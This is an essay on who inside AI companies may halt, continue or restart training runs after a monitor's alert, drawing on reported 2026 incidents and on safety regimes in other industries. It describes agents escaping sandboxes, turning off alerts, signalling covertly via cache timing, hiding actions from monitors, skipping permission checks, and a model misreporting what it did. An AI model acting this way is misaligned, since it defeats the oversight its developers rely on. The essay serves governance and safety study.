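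Continuing an AI experiment after an alert nearly always serves production. The director in the hacking test wants a result by morning, so his request is like the one from the plant with the broken pump. He might still call it an emergency, perhaps because the test will reveal a danger the company needs to know about. The nuclear clause suggests that he should then be able to say who needs protection right now and why no action within the rules would protect them, which he can't do if the result would be just as useful next week.

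Keeping a model running can be safer than stopping it, for example when it is halfway through repairing a live system. A responder could then let it finish that step, report the decision within the hour and stop the model afterwards.

### Independent advice and independent decisions

These regimes also differ in whether the adviser is independent of the person who decides. A clinical trial committee is independent of the sponsor, and NASA's technical authorities are independent of the program manager. At Überlingen, the controller and TCAS gave conflicting instructions, but the controller had no stake in whether the flight arrived on time. In a process plant, the person who authorises a bypass may work for the manager who wants the plant to keep running, unless the plant's procedure prevents it.

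The members of the committee that advised Argos had no stake in the drug, but the company, which did, still made the decision. The European guidance addresses this conflict of interest by involving senior managers from outside the trial and giving the committee a way to reach the regulator. The NRC itself decides whether a nuclear plant may run past a limit. This is stricter, but it requires a regulator whose staff understand the plant and can answer quickly.

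An automated monitor has no career or bonus to protect, but its independence still depends on who controls it. If the director's team can raise its thresholds, rewrite its instructions or decide which alerts reach the responder, the team can weaken the advice before anyone receives it. Changes to a monitor during a run should therefore need the same approval as a bypass.

### A worked override record

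The record below combines parts of these rules in a form that an AI company could use. It is an invented example, not an existing standard. In the example, a monitor's alert about a training run was correct, and staff have paused the run. The director wants to restart it before staff finish checking what else happened.

| Field | Entry | Modelled on |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Tuesday, 14:10: an agent in the training run read another team's files. Staff paused the run at 14:25. | – |
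| Type of override | The alert is true. The company would be accepting the remaining risk. | – |
| Reason for continuing | Production. Checking earlier transcripts will take 24 hours, and a day's halt costs $200,000. | Nuclear rules, which separate emergencies from continued operation |
| Evidence | The file server's log, which agents cannot edit, shows three reads, no changes and no outgoing traffic. An engineer closed the gap and tested the repair. | Written justification in clinical trials |
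| Still unknown | Whether other agents used the same gap earlier. | – |
| Added risk | Staff estimate that the chance of a serious breach over the next day is 0.1%, compared with 0.01% normally. With possible harm of $50 million, the expected added harm is $45,000. | NRC formula for running past a limit |
| Objection | The responder wants to wait for the transcript check. Her reasons are attached. | NASA's formal dissent |
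| Second approver | The security lead, who does not work on the run or report to the director, approved at 16:40. | Independent senior managers in clinical trials |
| Temporary restrictions | Agents have no network tools and can read only the run's own files. Any attempt to read others stops the run automatically. | Compensating measures in process plants |
| Expiry | Wednesday, 16:40. The run stops automatically unless both people sign a new record. | Time limits on bypasses |
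| People informed | The team whose files the agent read, and the person who approved the safety case, by 17:40. | One-hour reports to the NRC |
| Later review | Within five working days, by someone who neither requested nor approved the override. | NRC review of emergency departures |

The estimate of added risk is the least reliable entry. Continuing looks worthwhile because $45,000 is less than $200,000, but the decision would change if staff have underestimated the added risk by a factor of about four and a half. They could easily be that wrong about a model they don't fully understand. The security lead might reasonably refuse to sign, or agree to a restart only after staff have checked half the transcripts.

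The record also works only if the run stays paused while people fill it in. Otherwise the director could keep the run going for several more hours by filling it in slowly. If the only independent approver is asleep, or nobody can think of a restriction that would replace the failed protection, the run should stay paused until morning.

If staff conclude that an alert is false, they need to record only the evidence and who judged it, so that a reviewer can check the decision later. Requiring every field for each false alarm would encourage people to copy the previous entry, and the form would soon be no more useful as a safeguard than the Therac-25's P key, which operators routinely pressed to continue past error messages.

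To enforce the expiry, the company should use an automatic stop that it has already tested on that kind of run, because OpenAI's failed in September. It should also limit renewals. A team that signs a new record every day for a month has changed the conditions of its experiment and should have to justify the new conditions in a revised safety case.

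## Who may stop or continue inside an AI company

The override record needs a second approver. The security lead in the example can fill that role only if the company has given someone outside the project the power to refuse an override. OpenAI has described several people and groups with some power over its models.

| Person or group | Published power | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| User of a long-running session | Resume the work if the monitor paused it by mistake | One session |
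| Researchers and monitoring systems | Order Control Room to stop a job | One job |
| Paged responders | End the experiment | Experiments with the most severe alerts |
| Safety, security and research teams | Pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Activity with the most severe alerts |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommend safeguards | Models, mostly before release |
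| OpenAI's leadership | Approve or reject those recommendations | Models, mostly before release |
| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Oversee those decisions | Safety and security practices |

### Releases and running experiments

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, reviews whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Its recommendations range from approving a release to asking for more tests or stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, leadership can approve or reject this advice, and the board committee oversees the decisions.

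This procedure suits a release, because a company can usually postpone one for a week while people read test results. It is much too slow for the hacking test, in which agents may already be using a stolen password. The power to block a release also would not have protected anyone from the July break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of it.

The framework requires safeguards during development in one case, when a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. The leadership could therefore hold up training if the safeguards are too weak. In August, OpenAI explained why it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, but not who made the decision.

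Once an experiment is running, the responders and the 30-minute rule matter more. The rule applies to three teams, which may disagree. If the research team is sure that an alert is false but the security team isn't, they have not together established conclusively that it is false, so on a natural reading they should pause. Any one team's doubt would then be enough to require a pause. But when OpenAI announced the rule, it gave no procedure for dealing with a research team that continues anyway.

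OpenAI also didn't explain who may continue a run when an alert is correct. Perhaps nobody may, or perhaps the director keeps his usual authority over the run and is only expected, not required, to stop it. The clearest published permission to continue is for the user of a long-running session, who may resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI didn't mention anyone else who has to agree that the alarm was false.

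### The promise to clarify decision rights

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI promised to "clarify decision rights for misalignment incidents". These include the rights to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose other containment measures and approve a return to normal. It also promised to define which behaviour staff must escalate and which teams must take part in the response. The promise suggests that these rules were unclear to staff during the summer.

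OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI was still writing the framework for them. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job involving agents. The approver has real power over experiments, but Raj's account of the requirement doesn't identify that person.

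On 18 November, OpenAI added that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Decisions on whether the protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which seems to make the group's involvement optional. A review between stages also doesn't determine how to respond to an alert during a stage, unless the reviewers set stopping conditions in advance.

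OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the framework, response teams investigate incidents and, if necessary, contain them, following a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The framework doesn't identify who may halt a run or continue one against advice, but it lists seven officers and groups that may propose changes to the framework, including the general counsel and the chief information security officer.

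The response plan may contain the missing details. A company has good reason to keep its responders' names and phone numbers private, since an attacker could target them. But it could publish their roles and powers without that risk, and outsiders could then check after an incident whether the person who made the decision had the authority to make it.

The rules for releases may also change. In August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

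### What other developers have promised

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve AI companies as they stood in December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting plans to release a model, and eight for halting the development of one. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had both. xAI had conditions only for halting a release. Anthropic has since replaced the policy in the comparison, so its entry may not match its current commitments.

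The conditions for halting development mostly concern what a model can do. Meta, for example, promised to stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the danger. Google DeepMind set thresholds for dangerous uses of a model, for automating AI research and for misalignment. But a monitor's alert concerns something a model has done, such as escaping its sandbox. A model could do this without reaching any of these thresholds, so a commitment tied to them might give no guidance to whoever responds to the alert.

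A promise that "we will stop" also doesn't specify who can give the order. Amazon's policy made the development team responsible for applying the safeguards if a model crossed a critical threshold, but it was no more specific about halting. The team knows the model well but also has an interest in finishing it.

Companies have held back whole projects for reasons other than an alert. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its new advanced models by six weeks, and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. OpenAI has described its own pause in training as a choice it made despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. These decisions show that a company can slow down, but they give little evidence of who could stop a single run at short notice.

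### Five people or systems that could decide

A company could give the decision to the director, responders, a safety officer, an outside evaluator, the monitoring system itself, or some combination of these. The table compares their main strengths and weaknesses.

| Who decides | Speed | Knowledge of the experiment | Interest in the result | Who answers for a mistake | Effect of the monitor's errors |
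|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The director | Fast if awake | Usually the best | Strong | The director | He catches false alerts but may dismiss true ones |
| A responder who can stop, and an outsider who can let the run continue | Fast to stop, slower to continue | Moderate | Weak | Each for their own decision | False alerts cause short pauses |
| A safety officer or committee with a veto | Slow unless someone is on call | Varies | Weak | Clear for an officer, less so for a committee | They can compare alerts across experiments |
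| An outside evaluator | Usually slow | Poor at first | Depends on who pays | Hard to settle | The evaluator may be able to test the monitor |
| The monitoring system | Seconds or minutes | Limited to its data | None | Whoever approved the rule | Every false alert in its range stops work |

### The director

The director can usually explain an alert better than anyone else. Since most alerts are false, letting him decide should prevent many needless halts. It also keeps responsibility in one place. If other people can stop a run he has to answer for, he can blame them when it fails.

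But he also has the most to gain from continuing. It would be hard to make incidents count against him as much as missed deadlines do. In the earlier example, he would agree to halt only if he had to bear about $3 million of the harm, which few employees could pay. The threat of losing his job might have a similar effect, but it would also give him a strong reason to conceal an incident.

These problems concern only his power to continue. Letting him stop his own experiment is much less risky, since he has little reason to do so needlessly. Whoever decides whether to continue will need his knowledge, so a company that gives that decision to someone else should still require him to help on the night.

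### A responder who can stop but not continue

Under this arrangement, a responder can stop the run without anyone's agreement, but only someone outside the project can allow it to continue against the monitor's advice. Making it easier to stop than to continue is sensible if a needless pause does far less harm than a missed breach.

Suppose that the responder and a colleague each recognise 60% of real breaches and wrongly believe 20% of false alarms (invented figures), and that their mistakes are independent. If either can stop the run, it stops in 84% of real breaches and 36% of false alarms. If both must agree, it stops in 36% of real breaches and 4% of false alarms. Across the 109 alerts in the earlier example, letting either person stop the run would catch about four more real breaches than requiring both to agree, and cause 32 more needless halts. The extra halts would cost about $6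 million and prevent about $170 million of harm.

The benefit would be smaller if both people relied on the same misleading evidence, such as a transcript that an agent had faked. The second person should therefore look at a different record, such as the network log.

An outsider who runs similar tests for another team could often judge whether the director's evidence for continuing is good enough, without having to design the test herself. A director could object that an outsider won't understand the experiment and will either sign anything or refuse everything. But if nobody except the director can understand why it is safe to continue, nobody can check his judgement either, which is a good reason to wait.

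Responders may also stop too many runs, because the delays don't count against them. An audit could detect unnecessary stops the same way it detects wrongly dismissed alerts.

OpenAI lets paged responders end an experiment, as in the first half of this arrangement, but its 30-minute rule departs from the second half by letting the research teams help decide whether the alert is false.

### A safety officer or committee with a veto

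A safety officer sees alerts from many experiments and might notice a pattern that each project team would miss. At OpenAI, an officer who had heard about the agents' message board in both May and June would have been more likely to see in July that repairing a server was not enough. A safety officer can also speak for other teams and outsiders who would be harmed.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the leadership can reject and continue. If the group had a veto, a stopped run would stay stopped until the group changed its mind or someone with higher authority openly overruled it. The difference matters most when the leadership wants the result of the run.

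A committee can't easily meet within half an hour at night, and its members may each expect somebody else to object. A veto may also have no practical force if the chief executive can dismiss the officer who uses it. An officer whom the company blames for incidents but never for delays will probably be too cautious.

Supporters of a veto can answer the first objection by keeping one member on call and leaving the immediate stop to responders. The officer would then decide only whether to accept the danger when an alert is correct. The company could protect the officer's independence by requiring the board committee's consent for dismissal. Excessive caution is harder to fix, but requiring written reasons for every veto would at least let the company see how much delay each one caused and why.

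### An outside evaluator

An outside evaluator has no deadline to meet and no share in the company's profits, and people outside the company may suffer much of the harm if an AI escapes. These are good reasons to give outside evaluators some power over experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to follow Anthropic in giving evaluators more access.

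OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The details below come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by thezvi, who welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of Altman's promise.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information from the reports |
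| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run; the scope of a broader study of the monitors is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models, to help monitor and correct training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

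As thezvi describes them, none of these assignments includes the power to halt a run. METR comes closest to a running experiment, because it can examine monitoring records and saved versions of the model from training. If it found an escape that the monitors had missed, it would still have to persuade someone at OpenAI to act.

The evaluators influence the company mainly through what they can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Publication may help correct a company's behaviour over several months, but it is too slow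 to stop an agent that has already escaped.

According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An evaluator with that task could examine whether responders paused after 30 minutes, who let a run continue, and what reasons they recorded. It could find out whether people were ignoring halt recommendations without having the power to halt anything itself.

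If a company gave an evaluator the power to halt an experiment, the evaluator could make expensive mistakes because it didn't understand the experiment. It might also hesitate to use the power if the company could end its contract. If the evaluator decided against a halt and the company relied on that decision, it would be unclear who should be responsible for any resulting harm.

The company could avoid some of these problems by limiting an evaluator's power to holding a run for up to 24 hours while the board committee reviewed the evidence. In the earlier example, a mistaken hold would delay the run by at most one day, and the company would remain responsible for the final decision. The evaluator would still need a contract that the company couldn't end because of a hold.

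### The monitoring system itself

The monitoring system can act while everyone is asleep, and without the reluctance an employee might feel about annoying the director. OpenAI already allows this in some cases. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training work stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

An internet connection during training is a good trigger for an automatic stop because there is little to interpret. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, so a connection means something has gone wrong, whatever the model was trying to do. An alert about an agent's intentions would be a worse trigger because it would be wrong more often.

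A program can't answer for its mistakes, but the person who approved the rule can, just as an engineer answers for the pressure at which a safety valve opens. A more serious problem is that automatic stops can fail, as one did in September, and that OpenAI's agents have turned off alerts. Responders therefore need the power to stop a run by hand, even when the system should already have stopped it.

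An automatic stop also leaves a person to decide whether the rest of the test justifies the remaining danger.

### Protecting people who stop a run

A responder may hesitate to use her power to stop a run if she expects to suffer for it. In the earlier example, the best policy is to halt for every alert, although about 11 alerts are false for every real one. If each needless halt damages her standing with colleagues, each correct halt would have to improve it about 11 times as much to compensate. A correct halt may not improve her standing at all, because stopping the run in time prevents the harm that would have shown she was right.

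A company should judge a responder who stops a run by what she could reasonably have known at the time, as the US nuclear regulator planned to do with emergency departures from a licence. The director whose run she stopped shouldn't assess her performance. The company can also tell responders how many needless halts it expects. If a team has handled a hundred severe alerts without one needless halt, its responders are probably too reluctant to stop.

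Training can help, but it can also teach the wrong lesson. If Steve Bales had only been reprimanded for his needless abort in the Apollo simulation, without further training on alarms, he might have learned not to abort.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists employee reports among the ways the company may detect an incident. The framework does not protect employees who make such reports or stop a run, although other company policies may.

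### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. Published accounts describe a dispute over information sharing and open disagreement about safety, not over an order to halt an experiment. But the dispute may affect whether OpenAI's employees feel safe objecting to an experiment.

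OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave no further details in that statement. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

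The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property.

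Outsiders can't settle who is right from these statements. Before the dismissals, Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This suggests that OpenAI had tolerated open criticism at least until then, but his contact with METR, or his persistence, could still have become unwelcome later. OpenAI may also have evidence of a breach that it can't publish without revealing the information it wants to protect.

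The three researchers wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. According to KJZZ, the company said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators and an open culture of discussion.

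The dismissals could frighten other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because most employees can't see the evidence. A responder deciding whether to stop an important run may know only that three colleagues raised safety concerns and then lost their jobs. Telling her that nobody will suffer for speaking up may not reassure her much.

Before dismissing someone who has recently stopped a run or raised a safety concern, a company could put its reasons in writing and have a board committee check them. The committee could examine confidential evidence and report whether the company had treated similar breaches in the same way. This independent review would make it harder to dismiss someone on a pretext, while still allowing the company to dismiss someone who had seriously broken its rules.

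Staff who work with outside evaluators also need written rules, agreed beforehand, on what they may share. Without them, an employee who discusses a missed alert with METR may not know whether she is breaking company policy. She will probably say less, and the evaluator may never learn that anyone had advised stopping the run.

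## Who decides that a halted experiment may restart

Suppose the responder stops the hacking test at half past two. The director arrives at eight, learns that an engineer has closed the connection to the unknown machine, and restarts the test. If the agents had found two gaps and the engineer closed only one, the danger remains. Lifting a halt too early has the same effect as overriding it, but is less noticeable because nobody has to reject the alert. Something similar happened after OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July, when new agents got out through a weakness that the repairs had missed.

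A responder can stop a test on suspicion alone, but whoever restarts it needs to know how the agents got out, what other routes they could use, and whether training has taught the model to look for them. A stopped test can usually wait for those answers, but the director has a reason to hurry because every day of the halt delays his result.

If an outsider can stop the director from overriding the monitor but not from lifting the halt later, the director can wait and then restart the experiment. A system such as Control Room, which stops jobs by their ID, could leave a similar loophole. The director could submit the same test as a new job with a new ID, unless the person who approves its safety case knows about the halt and can refuse.

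### Four restarts at OpenAI

Besides the July evaluations, OpenAI restarted four kinds of halted work in 2026.

| Halted work | Restart | Published condition | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-running model | Several weeks before 20 July | None beyond OpenAI's own conclusion that it could restore access | A replay of old failures, without counts |
| Reinforcement learning for models intended for release | After two weeks, in August | Stronger environments and wider monitoring | A description of the changes |
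| The largest planned training run | 28 August | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Tests of Astra, but no results from the smaller runs meant to inform the decision |
| Training and use of the most capable models | 1 October | A closed gap and more adversarial testing | Results of attacks by OpenAI's own agents |

OpenAI didn't identify who approved the first three restarts, and press accounts of the fourth don't identify anyone either.

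### The long-running model

OpenAI paused the long-running model after it left its sandbox and evaded a scanner. Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests, retrained the model, added the session monitor, gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing, and replayed some of the model's earlier failures.

The monitor missed some misconduct in the replay. The model tried to reach colleagues' machines and kill every process it could. It also launched a second session of OpenAI's coding tool with a setting that skips the usual permission checks, which it didn't need for the task. OpenAI wrote that the misses "were all judged to be low-severity", but didn't say who judged them. If the team that built the monitor or wanted the model back did so, it had an interest in the result.

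Who judged the replay would have mattered less if there had been a written criterion beforehand. The replay was a failure if the monitor had to catch every attempt to enter another employee's machine, but it may have been a pass if the monitor only had to catch everything that does lasting damage, because the logins failed and the kill command timed out. Both rules are reasonable, but a company that chooses between them after seeing the results can choose the one it has met.

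OpenAI restarted cautiously in other respects. It restored only limited internal access, so a mistaken restart would do less harm. It also kept the monitor on and reported that improvement on the new tests had led to safer behaviour in real use. But the review covered one model in one kind of use, and the hacking tests that led to the July break-in had no such monitor. A restart review should therefore also check where else in the company the same failure could happen.

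### The August restarts

After the break-in, OpenAI let the halted research resume one type of work at a time. It first restored a restricted way of running code. Some types of work then resumed under the new controls, and others had to wait for changes.

This lets the least risky work restart without waiting for the rest, but work that is safe alone may not be safe in combination. Agents in separate runs had cooperated through Artifactory, the shared package service, so a reviewer who looked at one run at a time could have approved them all. Somebody also needs to review the services that the runs share.

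OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. On 18 August it said it was doing smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess the model's behaviour, validate the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that the run restarted on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI didn't publish the results of the smaller-scale work, so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence was or whether a bad result would have stopped the run from restarting.

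OpenAI did publish tests of Astra. In one, it gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the break-in, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI presented it as evidence for releasing Astra, while the restarted run was for future versions, which can be worse. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission.

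Twenty-three days after the large run restarted, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot through a gap in the DNS filtering. It is unclear whether this was the same run. Either way, the new requirements hadn't led OpenAI to find the gap.

### The October restart

OpenAI's next pause lasted 11 days. To test its repairs, the company had teams of AI agents attack the training environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for measuring performance, logging and checking identities, and the agents found flaws in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Agents that were supposed to work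 alone also signaled each other by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

OpenAI fixed weaknesses that the agents had found and restarted on 1 October. It explained on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that the attacks had revealed no way out that was both very easy to use and hidden from its monitors. This does not rule out a hidden route that is hard to use, or an easy route that the monitors can see. An easy, visible route is acceptable only if somebody stops the agents once the monitors have seen them, and in September the agent's run continued for two and a half hours after the alert. The Tribune reports that OpenAI improved its shutdown systems before restarting, but does not report any test of how quickly they worked.

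Agents may also be able to hide actions from monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. Their reviewers had found it in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had since patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

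Finding many flaws lets the company repair them, but it also suggests that others remain. The company could get a rough estimate of how many by comparing the lists of two independent teams. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws on the first team's list, so it probably found about half of all flaws, which makes the total about 30. The teams found 25 between them, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams rely on the same AI model and therefore miss the same flaws, but a company could still require such an estimate before a restart.

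OpenAI also changed the experiment. It now trains its frontier models with an "offline world" of saved web pages instead of the live internet. This makes a restart easier to justify because less depends on a filter working perfectly. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until its safeguards "justify broader internet access" but hasn't said what would justify it.

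### Anthropic's pause

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Pausing only the riskier environments interrupts less work than pausing all training, so a company may be willing to do it sooner and for longer. But the company has to identify the riskier environments correctly. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and the break-in began in other work.

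In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Even a firm promise to pause would have been incomplete without a condition for restarting, because a company could keep the promise by pausing only briefly.

### What counts as adequate

Critics of AI developers' safety policies object that the policies define much more precisely when a company must act than when it may resume. A policy may list the abilities that make a model dangerous, then require the company to reduce the danger to an "acceptable" level or add "adequate" safeguards, without defining either word. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has this problem at its Critical level, where it calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet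 a Critical standard. OpenAI therefore writes the standard that ends its own halt. When Astra reached that level in hacking, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A company can follow such a procedure perfectly without outsiders learning how much risk it accepted.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk.

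A company could write the criterion for a particular restart before the tests begin and give it to someone outside the project who can check that nobody changes it later. There are good reasons not to publish one fixed checklist for every restart. Every incident is different, and a standard written in June would have missed the weaknesses agents exploited in September. Publishing the exact tests could also help a model or an attacker prepare for them. More general standards are possible, though. RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, based on the kinds of attacker each level should withstand. No comparably established scale exists for deciding whether a monitor is good enough for an experiment to restart.

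### A higher bar for restarting

Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer should need stronger evidence of safety to resume work than to continue it. A thermostat similarly turns the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C, because with a single threshold of 20°C, small changes in temperature would keep switching the heating on and off.

In the earlier example, a day's halt costs $200,000 and a serious breach would do $50 million of harm. If a halt prevents all of that harm, it is worth its cost on any day when the chance of a serious breach is above 0.4%. Suppose staff estimate that chance each morning. The table compares a company that restarts as soon as the estimate falls below 0.4% with one that waits until it falls below 0.2%.

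| Day | Estimated chance of a breach | Restart below 0.4% | Restart below 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.30% | Runs | Runs |
| Tuesday | 0.50% | Stops | Stops |
| Wednesday | 0.35% | Restarts | Stays stopped |
| Thursday | 0.45% | Stops | Stays stopped |
| Friday | 0.30% | Restarts | Stays stopped |
| Saturday | 0.50% | Stops | Stays stopped |
| Sunday, after repairs | 0.10% | Restarts | Restarts |

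With a single threshold, the company stops and restarts three times. With two, it stops once and restarts after it has repaired something.

The second company pays $400,000 for its two extra idle days. If the estimates for Wednesday and Friday are accurate, it avoids only $325,000 of expected harm. But nobody repaired anything between Tuesday and Saturday, so the risk may have stayed the same while the estimates varied. The estimates average 0.42% over those five days, and at that level of risk the two idle days avoid $420,000 of expected harm. The company also avoids two extra restarts, each of which takes work and could go wrong.

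An incident is a reason to distrust the earlier risk estimate. If staff put the chance of an escape at 0.3% and one then happens, they may have been unlucky, or they may have underestimated the risk. A new estimate of 0.3% from the same method would therefore give little reassurance.

The stricter threshold for restarting can also keep safe work idle. On these figures, if repairs bring the risk down only to 0.3%, the second company loses about $50,000 a day by waiting. A large gap between the thresholds makes sense when the estimates are poor and restarts are expensive, and a small one when staff can measure the risk well. The proposal also doesn't solve the previous problem, because Alaga and Schuett don't define which safeguards would be adequate for each dangerous ability.

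### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

On 28 September, during its 11-day pause, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation on three subjects for frontier training. The fullest press account is 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

- **Alignment training.** Staff and AI agents would look for faulty training tasks that reward cheating. They would also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that set levels of this should block the run.
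- **Containment.** Attackers working for the company would test the sandbox and every service the model could touch, using saved versions of models from frontier training. Staff would store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them.
- **Monitoring.** The monitors would have to catch known kinds of misconduct reliably, and the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

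Under the proposal, a colleague would look for flaws in the case, estimate the risk independently, and present both in a dissent report that the training team would have to answer. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom could veto the run.

If any reviewer can veto a restart, only one of them has to notice a problem, just as when either of two people can stop a run. If each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, independently of the others, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time. Reviewers who read the same document will miss some of the same flaws, which is a good reason to have the dissent report.

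The leaders responsible for a training run would also have to answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The head of research, who reviews the case, may be one of those leaders. That overlap would be a serious problem if one person could approve the run alone, but it matters less when any of the other reviewers can refuse.

The case would remain open to challenge after approval. OpenAI proposes giving auditors and internal bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, enough access to check it. If someone discovered a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would follow a prepared plan to pause all affected training. Staff could also trace where a misaligned model had produced training data or graded other models, and remove its influence. Otherwise a company could abandon the model,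 as OpenAI did after the September escape, and still pass on some of its habits to the next one.

OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines in September. By late October, it was using safety cases to decide whether frontier training and evaluations could proceed, and these now included attacks by its own agents, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough, but thought full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice.

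### Objections from safety engineers

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers have since learned how they go wrong. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that AI researchers use the name but leave out much of the method. They were criticising earlier research on AI safety cases, but several of their objections also apply to OpenAI's proposal.

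Feakins and colleagues complain mainly that much of this research tries to justify a system after its developers have built it. The developers test the finished model, find no serious problem and conclude that it is safe to deploy. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests only add to the evidence from those decisions. A safety case should therefore begin with the first design decisions and continue until the system goes out of use. OpenAI's proposal partly meets this objection, since it covers training tasks and scoring as well as tests. But it applies only to reinforcement learning, and Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, because a decision at one stage can create a danger at another.

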